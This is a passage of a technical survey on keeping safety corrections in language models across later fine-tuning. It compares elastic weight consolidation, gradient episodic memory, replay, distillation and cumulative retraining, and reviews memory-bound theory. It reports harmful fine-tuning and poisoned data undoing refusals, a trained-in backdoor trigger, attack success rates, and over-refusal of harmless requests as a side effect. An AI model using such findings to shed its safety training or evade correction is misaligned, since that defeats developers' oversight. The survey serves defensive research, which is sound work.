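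In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored safety by training on a single example, a refusal to explain how to bypass security checks. Training on 100 harmful examples had raised Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful answers to 95.5%, and repeated training on this refusal lowered it to 0%. The method also worked on a trained-in trigger that had caused harmful answers 92.7% of the time. In Mistral 7B, it lowered the trigger's success rate from 82% to 18%, slightly below the model's original rate of harmful answers without any trigger.

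In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), direct preference optimization was usually the best method for restoring safety, but it made the models less useful. Guo and colleagues found that restoring safety changed scores on most general tests very little, although one model lost 11 points on a reading test. Restored refusals may also be as easy to lose as the original ones.

### Are reachable inputs all that matter?

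A hidden ability is arguably harmless if no input the model will actually receive can trigger it. A mistake bound counts only wrong answers, and whether a hypothesis stays in the version space also depends only on its answers. Removing everything that makes a failure possible might even do harm. Luo and colleagues' models used the dropped grammar rules to interpret text that contained them, and a model needs to recognize insecure code to warn a user about it.

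This objection is sound for a model whose weights never change and whose possible inputs are known. Neither condition holds in the loop of testing and training. Each correction changes the weights, so an input that was safe before it may trigger the old behaviour afterwards. If ten examples can restore a failure, later training on something else might restore it by accident, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can restore it deliberately.

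Testers and attackers also keep searching for inputs that nobody has tried. Users could always have asked the question about a fishing trip, but a developer who tested only the standard questions would have concluded that the model was safe.

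## Can penalties, gradient constraints and replay stand in for a version space?

Penalties, gradient constraints and replay can protect much of what a model learned earlier, but each only approximates a version space, so a corrected failure can return. The methods come from *continual learning*, the study of networks that learn tasks one after another. Elastic weight consolidation records which weights mattered for earlier tasks and penalizes changes to them. Gradient episodic memory uses stored examples to block harmful updates, and replay mixes stored examples into the new training data.

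### The ideal continual learner

Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, describe an exact method that many practical ones approximate. Let K₀ be the set of all weight settings and Lₜ the loss on task *t*. The learner goes through the tasks in order and at each one computes

Kₜ = the settings in Kₜ₋₁ that minimize Lₜ.

If at least one setting is optimal for every task, Kₜ contains exactly the settings that are optimal for tasks 1 to *t*. When each task is a correction, Kₜ is the joint solution set. It never grows, the order of the tasks doesn't affect it, and no setting in it repeats a corrected failure.

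In the earlier linear example, input A was (1, 0) with target +1, and input B was (0.8, 0.6) with target −1. Ordinary refitting on A and B in turn produced four mistakes, whereas the ideal learner makes two. It fits A by setting the first weight to 1, then changes only the second weight, setting it to −3 to fit B. The second weight has no effect on A, so the learner never gets A wrong again.

In general, a linear model with *n* weights that learns this way makes at most *n* mistakes, provided some setting of the weights fits every example. If the earlier corrections already determine the output on a new input, that output is right, because the setting that fits every example also satisfies those corrections. The model can therefore err only on an input that depends on a direction in which the weights are still free to move. Correcting the error removes one such direction, so the number of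 free directions left limits the number of future mistakes.

For linear regression, Peng and colleagues store one solution and a list of the free directions, and the list gets shorter as tasks accumulate. Nobody knows how to compute the corresponding set for a deep network. Even checking whether several simple sets of solutions have a point in common is NP-hard in general. Peng and colleagues also argue that the learner can't safely keep less than Kₜ or equivalent information, because a later task may need a setting the learner discarded.

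When a joint solution exists, the exact method has two other forms that are closer to practical training. The learner can minimize the newest loss while keeping every old loss at its minimum, which is the idea behind gradient episodic memory. Or it can minimize a sum of all the losses with any positive weights. Replay estimates the old losses in this sum from stored examples, and elastic weight consolidation replaces them with a simple formula.

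If two tasks have no solution in common, the ideal learner can become what Peng and colleagues call "obsessed with the past", staying with the solutions to the first task and never learning the second. One mislabelled counterexample could therefore permanently block later corrections, much as a wrong label can make the halving algorithm discard the right hypothesis.

### Elastic weight consolidation

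Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derive elastic weight consolidation (EWC) from Bayes' rule. For two tasks, A and B,

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant.

The first term on the right is the loss on B with its sign reversed. The second term, the posterior after task A, contains everything the learner needs to remember about A. That posterior is too complicated to store, so EWC approximates it with a Gaussian centred on θ_A, the weights at the end of training on A.

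Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the steps. Since θ_A minimizes −log p(θ | A), the slope there is zero, and the best quadratic approximation nearby is

−log p(θ | A) ≈ ½ (θ − θ_A)ᵀ H (θ − θ_A) + constant,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. This matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many for a large network. EWC keeps only the diagonal, with one number Fᵢ per weight. It estimates Fᵢ by the *Fisher information*, the average squared slope of the log-probability of an answer with respect to that weight. The loss for training on B becomes

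L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ)².

The factor λ sets how much the old task counts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that holds each weight near its old value and is stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task.

The penalty is small inside an ellipsoid around θ_A that is narrow along the important weights and wide along the unimportant ones. This region covers only the neighbourhood of one solution, not the whole joint solution set, and training can still leave it if the new loss outweighs the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that a large network has so many solutions to each task that one for B probably lies close to θ_A.

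"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on a network that learned to read handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved the first task better but left the weights too constrained to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned both. On sets of ten Atari games, an agent without EWC never learned to play more than one game at a time, while an agent with EWC learned several, with the help of a few separate weights for each game.

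Dropping everything but the diagonal can make the result depend on the order of the tasks. In the example with inputs A and B, take half the squared error as the loss. If A comes first, the penalty is (λ/2)(w₁ − 1)², which is exact, and training on B leads to the joint solution (1, −3). If B comes first, the weights after it are (−0.8, −0.6), and the penalty is

(λ/2) [0.64 (w₁ + 0.8)² + 0.36 (w₂ + 0.6)²].

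This penalty grows with any change to either weight, even when raising the first and lowering the second would leave the output on B unchanged. Training on A then moves only the first weight. With λ below about 0.69, the model gets B wrong again, and with λ above about 1.95, it doesn't learn A. Between these values, it gets both inputs right but reaches neither target. With the full matrix H, training would have reached (1, −3) for any positive λ.

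EWC therefore makes a repeated failure less likely but does not rule it out. The penalty gets stiffer with each task, but it can hold the weights far from a joint solution as firmly as near one.

Huszár found another source of order dependence, which appears from the third task onwards. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' description suggests a separate penalty around the solution to each earlier task. But the learner found its solution to task B while a penalty held it near its solution to task A, so penalising distance from both solutions counts A twice. Suppose three tasks favour different values of a single weight with equal strength. Each should have a third of the influence on the result. With separate penalties and λ = 1, the first task gets half, the second a sixth and the third a third.

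Huszár's remedy is a single penalty, centred on the most recent weights, that sums the Fisher information from all earlier tasks. Its storage does not grow with the number of tasks. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) uses this kind of penalty with LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

### Gradient episodic memory

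Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, store some examples from each old task and try to stop the loss on them from rising. In their method, GEM, g is the gradient of the new loss and gₖ is the gradient of the loss on the stored examples from task *k*. A gradient update with learning rate η changes task *k*'s loss by about −η g · gₖ. To first order, no stored loss rises if

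g · gₖ ≥ 0 for every old task *k*.

If g violates any of these conditions, GEM replaces it with the nearest vector that satisfies them all. This is a *projection*, as in the linear refits, but it projects the update instead of the weights. GEM finds this vector by solving a problem with one variable per old task, which is much easier than solving one with a variable per weight.

The conditions are a local version of the joint solution set. They determine only which directions are safe for small steps from the current weights.

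Step size matters even in the two-input example. After the model fits A exactly, the gradient of A's loss is zero, so GEM permits any first step towards B. With a learning rate of 0.1, that step lowers the output on A from 1 to 0.856. A's gradient is no longer zero, so GEM blocks further changes to the first weight, and the remaining steps fit B by changing only the second weight. The model ends up right about both inputs. With a learning rate of 1, the first step fits B completely and takes the output on A to −0.44, which is wrong. GEM loses the correction, as ordinary refitting does, because A's gradient was zero before that step and so placed no limit on it.

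With the smaller learning rate, the output on A also stays at 0.856 instead of returning to 1, because GEM prevents further damage but does not repair existing damage. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) argues more generally that GEM underuses its stored examples because it never trains on them.

GEM can also block a correction when a joint solution exists. In Schliserman and colleagues' four-weight network, learning either of two compatible tasks always undid the other. After training on the first task, only the weight u₂ is nonzero, so the two tasks' gradients point in opposite directions along u₂. If the first task's gradient is still nonzero, GEM removes the whole update, so the model keeps the first correction but never learns the second. This can't happen with convex losses, because a small step straight towards a joint solution lowers the new loss without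 raising any old one.

*Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) points out that each additional task further restricts the permitted update directions, so a model that has already learned many tasks may learn new ones very poorly.

In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments, GEM outperformed EWC. One network learned 20 tasks in sequence, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. After five passes through each task's data, average accuracy was 43% with ordinary training, 61% with EWC and 89% with GEM. Training on all the tasks mixed together also gave 89%. However, GEM could store 5,120 examples, about a quarter of the training images, and a developer who can store that much has less need for a substitute for the past data.

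GEM also has to compute a gradient for every old task at every step. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replace the separate conditions with one. Their method, A-GEM, computes a single gradient g_ref from a random batch of stored examples. If g · g_ref is negative, it uses

g̃ = g − (g · g_ref / ‖g_ref‖²) g_ref,

which removes the part of the update that would raise the average stored loss. This is much faster, and it can improve average accuracy because no single task can veto an update. But Chaudhry and colleagues note that GEM protects individual tasks better in the worst case. Among a hundred stored corrections, A-GEM could let one fail completely if small improvements on the other 99 made up for it.

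If the steps were small enough and every counterexample counted as its own task, GEM would largely restore two properties of elimination: corrected failures would not return, and the number of satisfied corrections would never fall. A-GEM preserves neither property for individual corrections. With both methods, the result still depends on the order of the counterexamples, because the permitted steps depend on the weights produced by earlier training.

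### Replay and distillation

Replay trains on the stored examples directly. The loss becomes

L_new(θ) + β L_stored(θ),

where β sets the weight of the stored examples. They act as soft constraints. The model may get one wrong again, but the total loss then rises and later updates pull it back.

If a joint solution exists and training finds the lowest possible total loss, the value of β makes no difference, because the model fits every example. Otherwise, β sets how much old behaviour the model gives up for new behaviour. Replay can prevent repeated failures only on the stored examples, and only if training gets the loss on them close to zero. Any single update can still raise that loss. Replay is most like hypothesis elimination in how it treats the order of examples. The total loss is a sum, which is the same in any order, so order can matter only through the starting weights and the training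 process.

Most replay methods store only a sample of the old data. Peng and colleagues prove that if the sample is large enough, the trained model's total error across all tasks will be close to the minimum. This guarantee allows most of the remaining error to fall on one task, whereas hard limits on each old loss would give a separate guarantee for each task. The theorem also requires many more stored examples than the model has weights, so it can't explain why a few hundred examples would protect a language model.

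In *distillation*, the developer stores the outputs of an earlier version of the model and trains the new version to match them instead of the right answers. *Dark Experience Replay* (DER) stores the logits for each example and penalizes the squared difference from the current ones. This preserves more detail about the old model, including its errors, than training on the right answers would.

### Retaining old behaviour or teaching new behaviour

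Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the two targets in the experiment described earlier, in which chat models learned code, summaries and science questions in turn. They mixed the same 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests that looked dangerous, with helpful answers. The table gives average results over three task orders:

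| Training | Mistral-7B: harmful requests answered | Mistral-7B: harmless requests refused | Llama-3-8B: harmful requests answered | Llama-3-8B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replay with supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching the original logits | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
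| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Replay with supplied answers lowered the original Mistral model's rate of answering harmful requests by 51 percentage points and raised its rate of refusing harmless ones by 53 points. Matching the original logits changed each rate by only about 5 points.

Supplied answers made Mistral refuse far more harmful requests than it originally had, and its refusals of harmless requests rose too. Distillation preserved Mistral's original behaviour, which included answering about half of the harmful requests. Llama already refused most of the harmless requests in this test, so the side effect is easier to see in a second test. In that test, supplied answers raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 5% to 25%, while distillation left them almost unchanged.

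Scores on the three ordinary tasks were similar with and without replay, so they did not show the extra refusals. A larger share of harmless examples helped somewhat. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 250 of each kind with the combined method on Mistral, refusals of harmless requests fell by 11 to 15 points in the two task orders tested, while answers to harmful requests rose by 1 to 6 points.

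Replay also made the results depend much less on the order of the tasks. Without it, Mistral answered between 58% and 76% of harmful requests, depending on the order, and Llama answered between 20% and 52%. With the combined method, the ranges were 6% to 9% for Mistral and 1% to 2% for Llama.

The experiment doesn't show whether replay keeps individual corrections. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado chose only examples that the original model handled properly, and they tested the models on other requests. To preserve a correction by distillation, a developer would have to store the corrected model's logits, because the original model's logits would preserve the failure.

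Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried SafeLoRA, which projects the finished weight changes onto directions associated with safety training instead of storing examples. With SafeLoRA, Llama's rate of answering harmful requests fell from 38% to 20%, but its rate of refusing harmless ones rose from 11% to 44%. The same setting made Mistral slightly less safe than it was with no protection.

### Harmless and poisoned training data

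*Unforgotten Safety* compared EWC, A-GEM, DER and *Learning without Forgetting* (LwF). The researchers first trained Llama-2 7B on 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it on maths, film reviews or code. LwF stores no old examples and trains the model to keep its internal activations on the new data close to those of the safety-trained model.

In a second test, 10% of the new data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. The researchers left EWC out of this test because of its poor results in the first. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after fine-tuning:

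| Method | Maths, harmless data | Maths, 10% harmful | Code, harmless data | Code, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 86.9% |
| EWC | 44.8% | – | 8.7% | – |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 16.6% | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.7% | 4.3% | 4.3% |

EWC protected safety least on maths, and on code it cut the share of programming problems solved from 21% to 9%. We'd expect a penalty to be too weak in one case and too restrictive in another if it resists changes to the wrong combinations of weights, as in the two-input example. A better choice of λ might have helped.

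A-GEM was about as safe as DER on harmless data but much less safe on poisoned data. The poisoned examples contradict the stored refusals, so no setting of the weights fits both. *Unforgotten Safety* attributes the drop in safety to this conflict, which earlier work had found difficult for projection methods. It may also have contributed that A-GEM only blocks updates that would raise the average loss on the stored examples and doesn't undo earlier damage, whereas DER keeps training on those examples.

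LwF failed suddenly as the share of harmful examples increased. On maths data with 20% harmful examples, 56% of harmful requests succeeded with LwF and 3.5% with DER. LwF's reported rates are identical at 0% and 10% harmful examples on all three tasks. This may be a copying error, so its apparent success at 10% is uncertain.

DER's results here look much better than distillation's result on Mistral in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, but the two are compatible. DER's logits came from a model that had just received safety training, while the logits for distillation came from a model that often answered harmful requests. However, after training on the poisoned data, the model trained with DER refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with about 1% for the unprotected model.

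Giving priority to old examples is also useful when new data are poisoned. A learner that prioritizes old refusals will resist an attacker who tries to train them away, but it will equally resist a developer who has found that an old correction was wrong, because the method doesn't distinguish between them. The developer would have to delete the old example from memory, which is simple with replay but much harder with EWC's combined penalty.

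### Choosing which examples to store

Peng and colleagues' guarantee for replay depends on how many examples the developer stores, not which ones, as long as they are a random sample. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested whether choosing the examples deliberately works better. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a small number of safety examples from a pool of 2,483.

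Refusals of harmful requests were the most effective kind of example. The others were safe but cooperative answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and ordinary helpful answers. Pham and colleagues then selected only refusals of harmful requests and drew them evenly from different categories of harm. The table compares this selection with random choice by the share of attacks that succeeded:

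| Safety examples added | Random choice | Refusals from every category |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Selection helped most with 100 to 150 examples and made little difference with 1,000. Quantity mattered more, since 250 random examples gave better protection than 150 selected ones. But the models also refused more harmless requests as the number of safety examples grew. These results compare models after fine-tuning, and part of the benefit may come from the models learning safety anew rather than retaining it.

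A developer with thousands of red-teaming corrections could use the same approach to pick a few hundred for replay. A sample that covers every category may keep the average attack rate low, but the loss has no term for the corrections left out, so the model retains those only if training on the sample happens to preserve them too.

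## How much must a learner remember to keep every correction?

To be sure of keeping every correction, a learner generally has to remember which hypotheses past corrections have not ruled out. Two numbers are enough for the message filter, but for some other hypothesis classes the memory required grows in proportion to the number of tasks, unless the learner can revisit earlier tasks.

### Perfect memory

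Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, study learners that see tasks one after another and must never forget any of them. Each task has a yes-or-no test of whether a setting of the weights is good enough, for example whether its average loss is below some limit. The settings that pass are the task's solution set. As with the ideal continual learner, the weights must always lie in the intersection of the solution sets of all tasks seen so far.

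Knoblauch and colleagues prove that finding a point in this intersection is NP-hard if the possible solution sets include all polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes such as cubes and pyramids. Even a linear model has solution sets of this kind if the test allows an error of at most ε on every example, because each example then restricts the weights to the space between two parallel planes.

That example also shows a limit of the theorem. If a linear model keeps the inequalities from its past examples, linear programming can find weights that satisfy all of them in polynomial time, so the hardness for polytopes must come from something other than finding a point that satisfies a stored list of inequalities. Neural networks have more complicated solution sets, and linear programming doesn't apply to them.

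The other main result is that, under certain conditions, a learner that never forgets must have perfect memory. Two settings of the weights are *equivalent* if no possible task accepts one and rejects the other. A learner has *perfect memory* if its current weights and anything else it stores are enough to reconstruct at least one setting from every group of equivalent settings that all past tasks accept, and no setting that any past task rejects. Such a learner can rebuild the version space, apart from duplicates.

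Keeping every correction can take little memory. The filter needs to store only the lowest and highest surviving rules, as in candidate elimination. Each is a number from 1 to 8, so together they take six bits, however many messages arrive. If the surviving rules could be any subset of the class, the learner would need about one bit for every rule in the class.

The simplest version of the theorem assumes that every group of equivalent settings is the whole solution set of some possible task. A more general version needs only a finite series of tasks that together single out the group. But this version also assumes that the learner's reconstructed set never regains a setting it has lost, so the theorem partly assumes elimination instead of deriving it.

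Both proofs also require the learner to tell whether a new task is compatible with the earlier ones. In a realizable problem, every new task is compatible, so a learner can sometimes manage with less memory. Suppose the filter starts with rule 8 and, whenever it wrongly passes a message, switches to the rule whose number is that message's score. Its rule number never falls below the right one, so it never blocks a harmless message and never has to raise the number. The filter therefore keeps every correction while storing only one number.

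This number doesn't show which lower rules the harmless messages have ruled out, so the learner can't take a vote among the remaining rules. It can make up to seven mistakes, compared with three for the halving algorithm, which needs to remember both ends of the range.

Knoblauch and colleagues use their theorem to explain why methods that store examples had done better in experiments than methods that penalize changes to the weights. The explanation is plausible, but the theorem concerns learners that never forget and doesn't establish how much memory a learner needs to forget only a little. They also point out that many NP-hard problems have fast approximate methods with guarantees, and that nobody had yet tried to derive such a method for continual learning. A narrower range of tasks might also make the problem easier.

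### One pass or many

*Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) studies the memory needed in realizable problems. The learner works through *k* tasks, each a source of labelled examples. It may draw any number of examples from the current task, but it carries only a fixed number of bits to the next one. At the end, its error rate on every task must be at most ε.

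Let *d* be the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way, and let each input take *b* bits to write down. About *db* bits are then enough to write down any rule in the class. But for some classes, a learner that sees each task only once needs memory proportional to

kdb/ε.

With 1,000 tasks and an error rate of 1%, this is 100,000 times *db*, ignoring constant factors. Finding the right rule in one pass can therefore take far more memory than storing it.

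A simplified version of the proof shows why. Suppose messages fall into *k* topics, and all messages are harmless except in one restricted topic, where only a short list of messages is harmless. Each of the first *k* tasks shows the learner the listed harmless messages from one topic. The last task shows harmful messages from the restricted topic.

To tell the harmful messages apart from the harmless ones, the learner needs to remember the list for that topic. But it can't know during the first *k* tasks which topic will matter, so it has to remember something about all of them. It could instead memorize the harmful messages at the end, but the proof includes so many of them that this takes just as much memory.

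The requirement falls steeply if the learner can go through the whole sequence several times. Chen and colleagues give a method that makes *c* passes and needs memory of about

(k/ε)^(2/c) db,

apart from factors that depend on *c* and the logarithm of k/ε. In the same example, the multiple of *db* falls from 100,000 with one pass to about 316 with four passes and 10 with ten. After about 4 ln(k/ε) passes, or 47 here, little more than the logarithmic factors remains.

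The method applies multiplicative weights to the examples instead of the hypotheses. In each pass, the learner trains a classifier on a small sample and stores it. The next pass gives more weight to examples that the stored classifiers got wrong. The learner doesn't have to store these weights, because it can compute a new example's weight by running the stored classifiers on it. It then accepts the example into the sample with a probability that depends on the weight. The final answer is a majority vote of the classifiers.

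This vote may not match any rule in the class. Chen and colleagues prove that if the learner must end with a rule from the class, *c* passes can reduce the memory by a factor of at most about *c*³. Ten passes would then leave the memory at roughly 100 times *db* instead of 10 times *db*. They think neural networks avoid this restriction because a network can compute functions outside the class. But a developer who wanted to deploy one network would still have to train it to imitate the vote.

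These lower bounds apply to classes designed to be hard, and other classes may need much less memory. Extra passes require access to the earlier tasks, so a developer usually has to store the old counterexamples outside the model, as in replay. The bounds also apply only to a learner that must be right about every task at the end. The perceptron stores no examples and still has a mistake bound, because a mistake bound allows it to forget along the way.

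### When a checker supplies the counterexamples

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program that meets a specification. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, analyse a common method called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*. A learner proposes programs, and a checker answers with counterexamples, as in Angluin's setting. The learner also receives a stream of positive examples, which are inputs that the right program accepts.

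The learner usually stores every example and proposes a program that fits them all, which makes it a consistent learner. The process must therefore end if there are finitely many candidate programs, but it may go on forever if there are infinitely many.

For infinite classes, Jha and Seshia compare a learner with unlimited memory to one that keeps only its current program, the latest examples and a finite amount of other information. They also vary the kind of counterexample the checker supplies.

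Getting the smallest counterexample instead of an arbitrary one doesn't change which programs a learner can eventually find, whether or not its memory is limited. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) gives the example of a program that should accept only the points in a small square around the origin. If the learner starts by accepting everything, the counterexamples nearest the origin soon reveal all four sides. An arbitrary counterexample might be far away and reveal little, but the learner can then propose programs that each accept a single nearer point, until the checker rejects one. This finds the nearest counterexample, and the learner has to remember only the nearest one so far.

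A fixed limit on the size of counterexamples makes the checker less useful. Suppose that either every message is allowed or exactly one is forbidden. If a learner proposes that every message is allowed, an unrestricted checker immediately returns the forbidden message, if there is one. A checker that tries only messages of up to 1,000 words never finds a forbidden message longer than that. Examples of allowed messages can't settle the question either, however many the learner can remember, because the forbidden message might be one that hasn't appeared yet. Similarly, red-teamers who test only short conversations miss failures that need long ones.

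Some checkers report a counterexample only if it is smaller than the largest positive example so far. Testers do something similar when they look for bugs by slightly changing inputs known to work. With unlimited memory, a learner can find strictly fewer programs with this checker than with an unrestricted one. Jha and Seshia argue that when memory is limited, each checker works for some classes where the other fails, because the restricted checker's answers contain information about past examples.

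A learner can use these answers to recover examples it has discarded, because the checker keeps a record of the largest one. The learner proposes a program that accepts only a single input, one it knows to be wrong. The checker reports the error only if some positive example was larger than that input. The learner repeats this with larger wrong inputs until the checker reports no error, which means that no past example was larger. It then tests every smaller input separately, by proposing a program that accepts only that input.

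This technique works, but Jha and Seshia's example doesn't show that a learner with an unrestricted checker would fail. Their learner discards inputs while it is guessing a program that accepts infinitely many inputs, and it needs the discarded ones again if the right program accepts only finitely many. An unrestricted checker would find an error in that guess at once. The learner could therefore keep its inputs until a guess passed the check, and would never discard any it needed.

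A learner that stores examples may not need all of them. In the filter, two messages are enough to identify any rule, the highest-scoring one that the filter should pass and the lowest-scoring one that it should block. The *teaching dimension* of a class of rules is the smallest number of well-chosen examples that is enough to identify any rule in it, so the filter's is two. But if at most one of *n* messages is forbidden, a learner needs all *n* examples to establish that none is. Jha and Seshia prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of examples is NP-hard in general.

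### Learners that remember only their current hypothesis

Incremental fine-tuning carries only the model's weights from one correction to the next. Learning theory has a similar learner in a setting called *learning in the limit*, which Gold introduced in 1967. In this setting, a learner sees an endless stream of examples and succeeds if it eventually reaches a correct hypothesis and never changes it again. It doesn't have to know when it has succeeded, and there needn't be a bound on how many mistakes it makes before then.

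An *iterative* learner computes each new hypothesis from only its current hypothesis and the latest example. This restriction makes some classes impossible to learn. *Learning Half-Spaces and Other Concept Classes in the Limit with Iterative Learners* (Khazraei, Kötzing and Seidel, 2020) describes one such class, which amounts to a filter that should allow either every message or only those on some finite list.

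A learner with full memory can allow everything until it sees a forbidden message, then allow only the messages it has seen labelled as allowed. An iterative learner can't do this for every list. If the right answer is to allow everything, its hypothesis must eventually stop changing, and it then keeps no record of further allowed messages. If a forbidden message arrives later, the learner can't recover those unrecorded messages.

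The order of the examples can make up for the missing memory. If the messages are numbered and arrive in numerical order, the first forbidden message shows that all the earlier ones were allowed. Khazraei and colleagues note that an iterative learner can then learn the class, but examples from red-teaming don't arrive in such an order.

An iterative learner can also store some examples inside its hypothesis, because the same rule can have many descriptions. For instance, a program can list past examples in a comment without changing what it computes. Khazraei and colleagues use this freedom to learn half-spaces, the rules a perceptron uses to divide inputs by a flat boundary. Their learner collects examples in its description until they determine one half-space, then ignores all further examples that agree with it.

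Researchers have also asked what such learners lose if they must change their hypotheses in an orderly way:

- A *conservative* learner keeps its hypothesis as long as that hypothesis agrees with all the examples so far.
- *U-shaped* learning means being right, then wrong, then right again. Children do this when they say "went", then "goed", then "went" again.
- A *strongly non-U-shaped* learner avoids this and also keeps the exact description of a right hypothesis.
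- A *decisive* learner never returns to a rule that it has abandoned, whether the rule was right or wrong.
- A *cautious* learner never replaces its rule with one that accepts strictly fewer inputs.

Kötzing and Seidel (2020), in *Learning Languages in the Limit from Positive Information*, map how these restrictions affect learners that see only positive examples and use finitely many memory states. For the restrictions in the table, the results are the same as for iterative learners. The last column gives the results that Khazraei and colleagues report for iterative learners with labelled examples.

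| Restriction | Positive examples only | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | some classes lost | some classes lost |
| Strongly non-U-shaped | some classes lost | some classes lost |
| Non-U-shaped | nothing lost | open |
| Decisive | nothing lost | open |
| Cautious | nothing lost | some classes lost |

Being conservative doesn't reduce what a learner can learn from labelled examples when it has full memory, so the loss comes from the limit on memory. A conservative learner can't change its description to record an example that its rule already gets right. Training a model only on its failures has a similar drawback, because its successes don't change the weights.

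The class of rules that forbid at most one message shows how caution can limit a learner. A learner must at some point guess that every message is allowed, or it would fail when that is true. If a forbidden message then appears, it must move to a narrower rule.

### Is returning to an abandoned hypothesis always a defect?

Returning to an abandoned hypothesis is a defect if the learner also returns to exactly the same memory. If a deterministic learner makes a mistake and later returns to the state it was in before that mistake, an adversary can repeat the same examples forever. The learner will go through the same states and make the same mistake each time, so it has no mistake bound. The one-weight filter with a learning rate of 5 fails in this way.

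Kötzing and Seidel prove that if a learner in their setting can learn a class with finitely many memory states, another can learn that class without ever returning to a state it has left. The proof adds a record of visited states to the learner's memory. When the original learner would return to an old state, the new one stays in its current state and uses the record to work out an equivalent hypothesis.

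A learner can also return to the same behaviour with a different memory. In the weighted majority example with sixteen rules, the learner repeated a mistake but was closer to the right answer. So when a corrected failure reappears in a language model, training may still have made lasting progress.

A learner should sometimes return to a rule it has abandoned. If a wrong label makes a decisive learner abandon the right rule, it can't return to that rule, and neither can the halving algorithm.

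The table shows which classes a learner can eventually learn, not how many mistakes it makes or how long it takes. So even with correct labels, it doesn't show that avoiding U-shaped learning is practical. A learner that never goes from right to wrong and back might reach the right rule much later than one that does. Mistakes and delay both matter for a deployed model, because users are exposed to every wrong version along the way.

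## Is retraining on all past failures better than fine-tuning on new ones?

Retraining on all past failures is better at keeping old corrections, if the training succeeds on every failure. Incremental fine-tuning uses only the new counterexamples, so an update can undo earlier corrections. In *cumulative retraining*, the developer stores every counterexample outside the model and trains on all of them in each round. This takes more computation, and it doesn't protect behaviour that the stored counterexamples don't cover.

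### Fitting the whole store

If a developer always trains until the model is right about every stored counterexample, the model is a consistent learner on those examples, and no recorded failure can recur in a version that has finished training. The bound for consistent learners then also applies, so testers can find at most |H| − 1 failures if the network can compute |H| different rules and one of them is right about every input.

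This guarantee is weak because |H| may be extremely large for a language model. Training could satisfy it by memorizing the stored prompts, as the lookup-table filter does. The much smaller halving bound doesn't apply to a single deployed network.

The guarantee also fails if training leaves even one stored failure uncorrected, because testers can then report that failure in every round without ruling out anything new. This can happen with the one-weight filter even if the developer stores the messages with scores 6 and 3 and trains on both. With a learning rate of 5, the threshold keeps jumping between 8 and 3, whereas with a learning rate of 1, it falls from 8 to 6, where the filter is right about both.

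A perfect fit is hard to establish for a language model because the model usually samples its words randomly. If it responds properly to each of 10,000 stored prompts 99.9% of the time, it will fail on an average of ten each time the developer tests them all. The guarantee also ends if the developer later trains the model on a new skill without including the stored prompts in the training data.

### Current weights or an earlier checkpoint

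Cumulative retraining can start from the current weights or from an earlier *checkpoint* (a saved version of the weights), such as the model before any corrections. The starting point can determine which of the many consistent rules training produces. Suppose earlier training left the filter's threshold at 1. With a learning rate of 1, retraining on scores 6 and 3 from that threshold raises it to 4, while retraining from the original threshold of 8 lowers it to 6. Both filters fit the store, but they classify scores 4 and 5 differently.

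If the developer always restarts from the same checkpoint, the result depends on which counterexamples are in the store, not on the order in which testers found them, apart from randomness in training. Hypothesis elimination has the same property. Retraining from the current weights doesn't, because those weights still carry the effects of every earlier round.

The table compares the procedures for a developer who collects 1,000 counterexamples in each of 20 rounds and makes one pass through the training data per round:

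| Training in each round | Examples processed in total | Recorded failures | Other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| New failures only | 20,000 | Can return | Side effects of 20 rounds can build up |
| All failures, from the current weights | 210,000 | Don't return if the fit is perfect | Side effects of 20 rounds can build up |
| All failures, from an earlier checkpoint | 210,000, plus any other training since the checkpoint | Don't return if the fit is perfect | Side effects of one round, but the model loses anything else it learned since the checkpoint |

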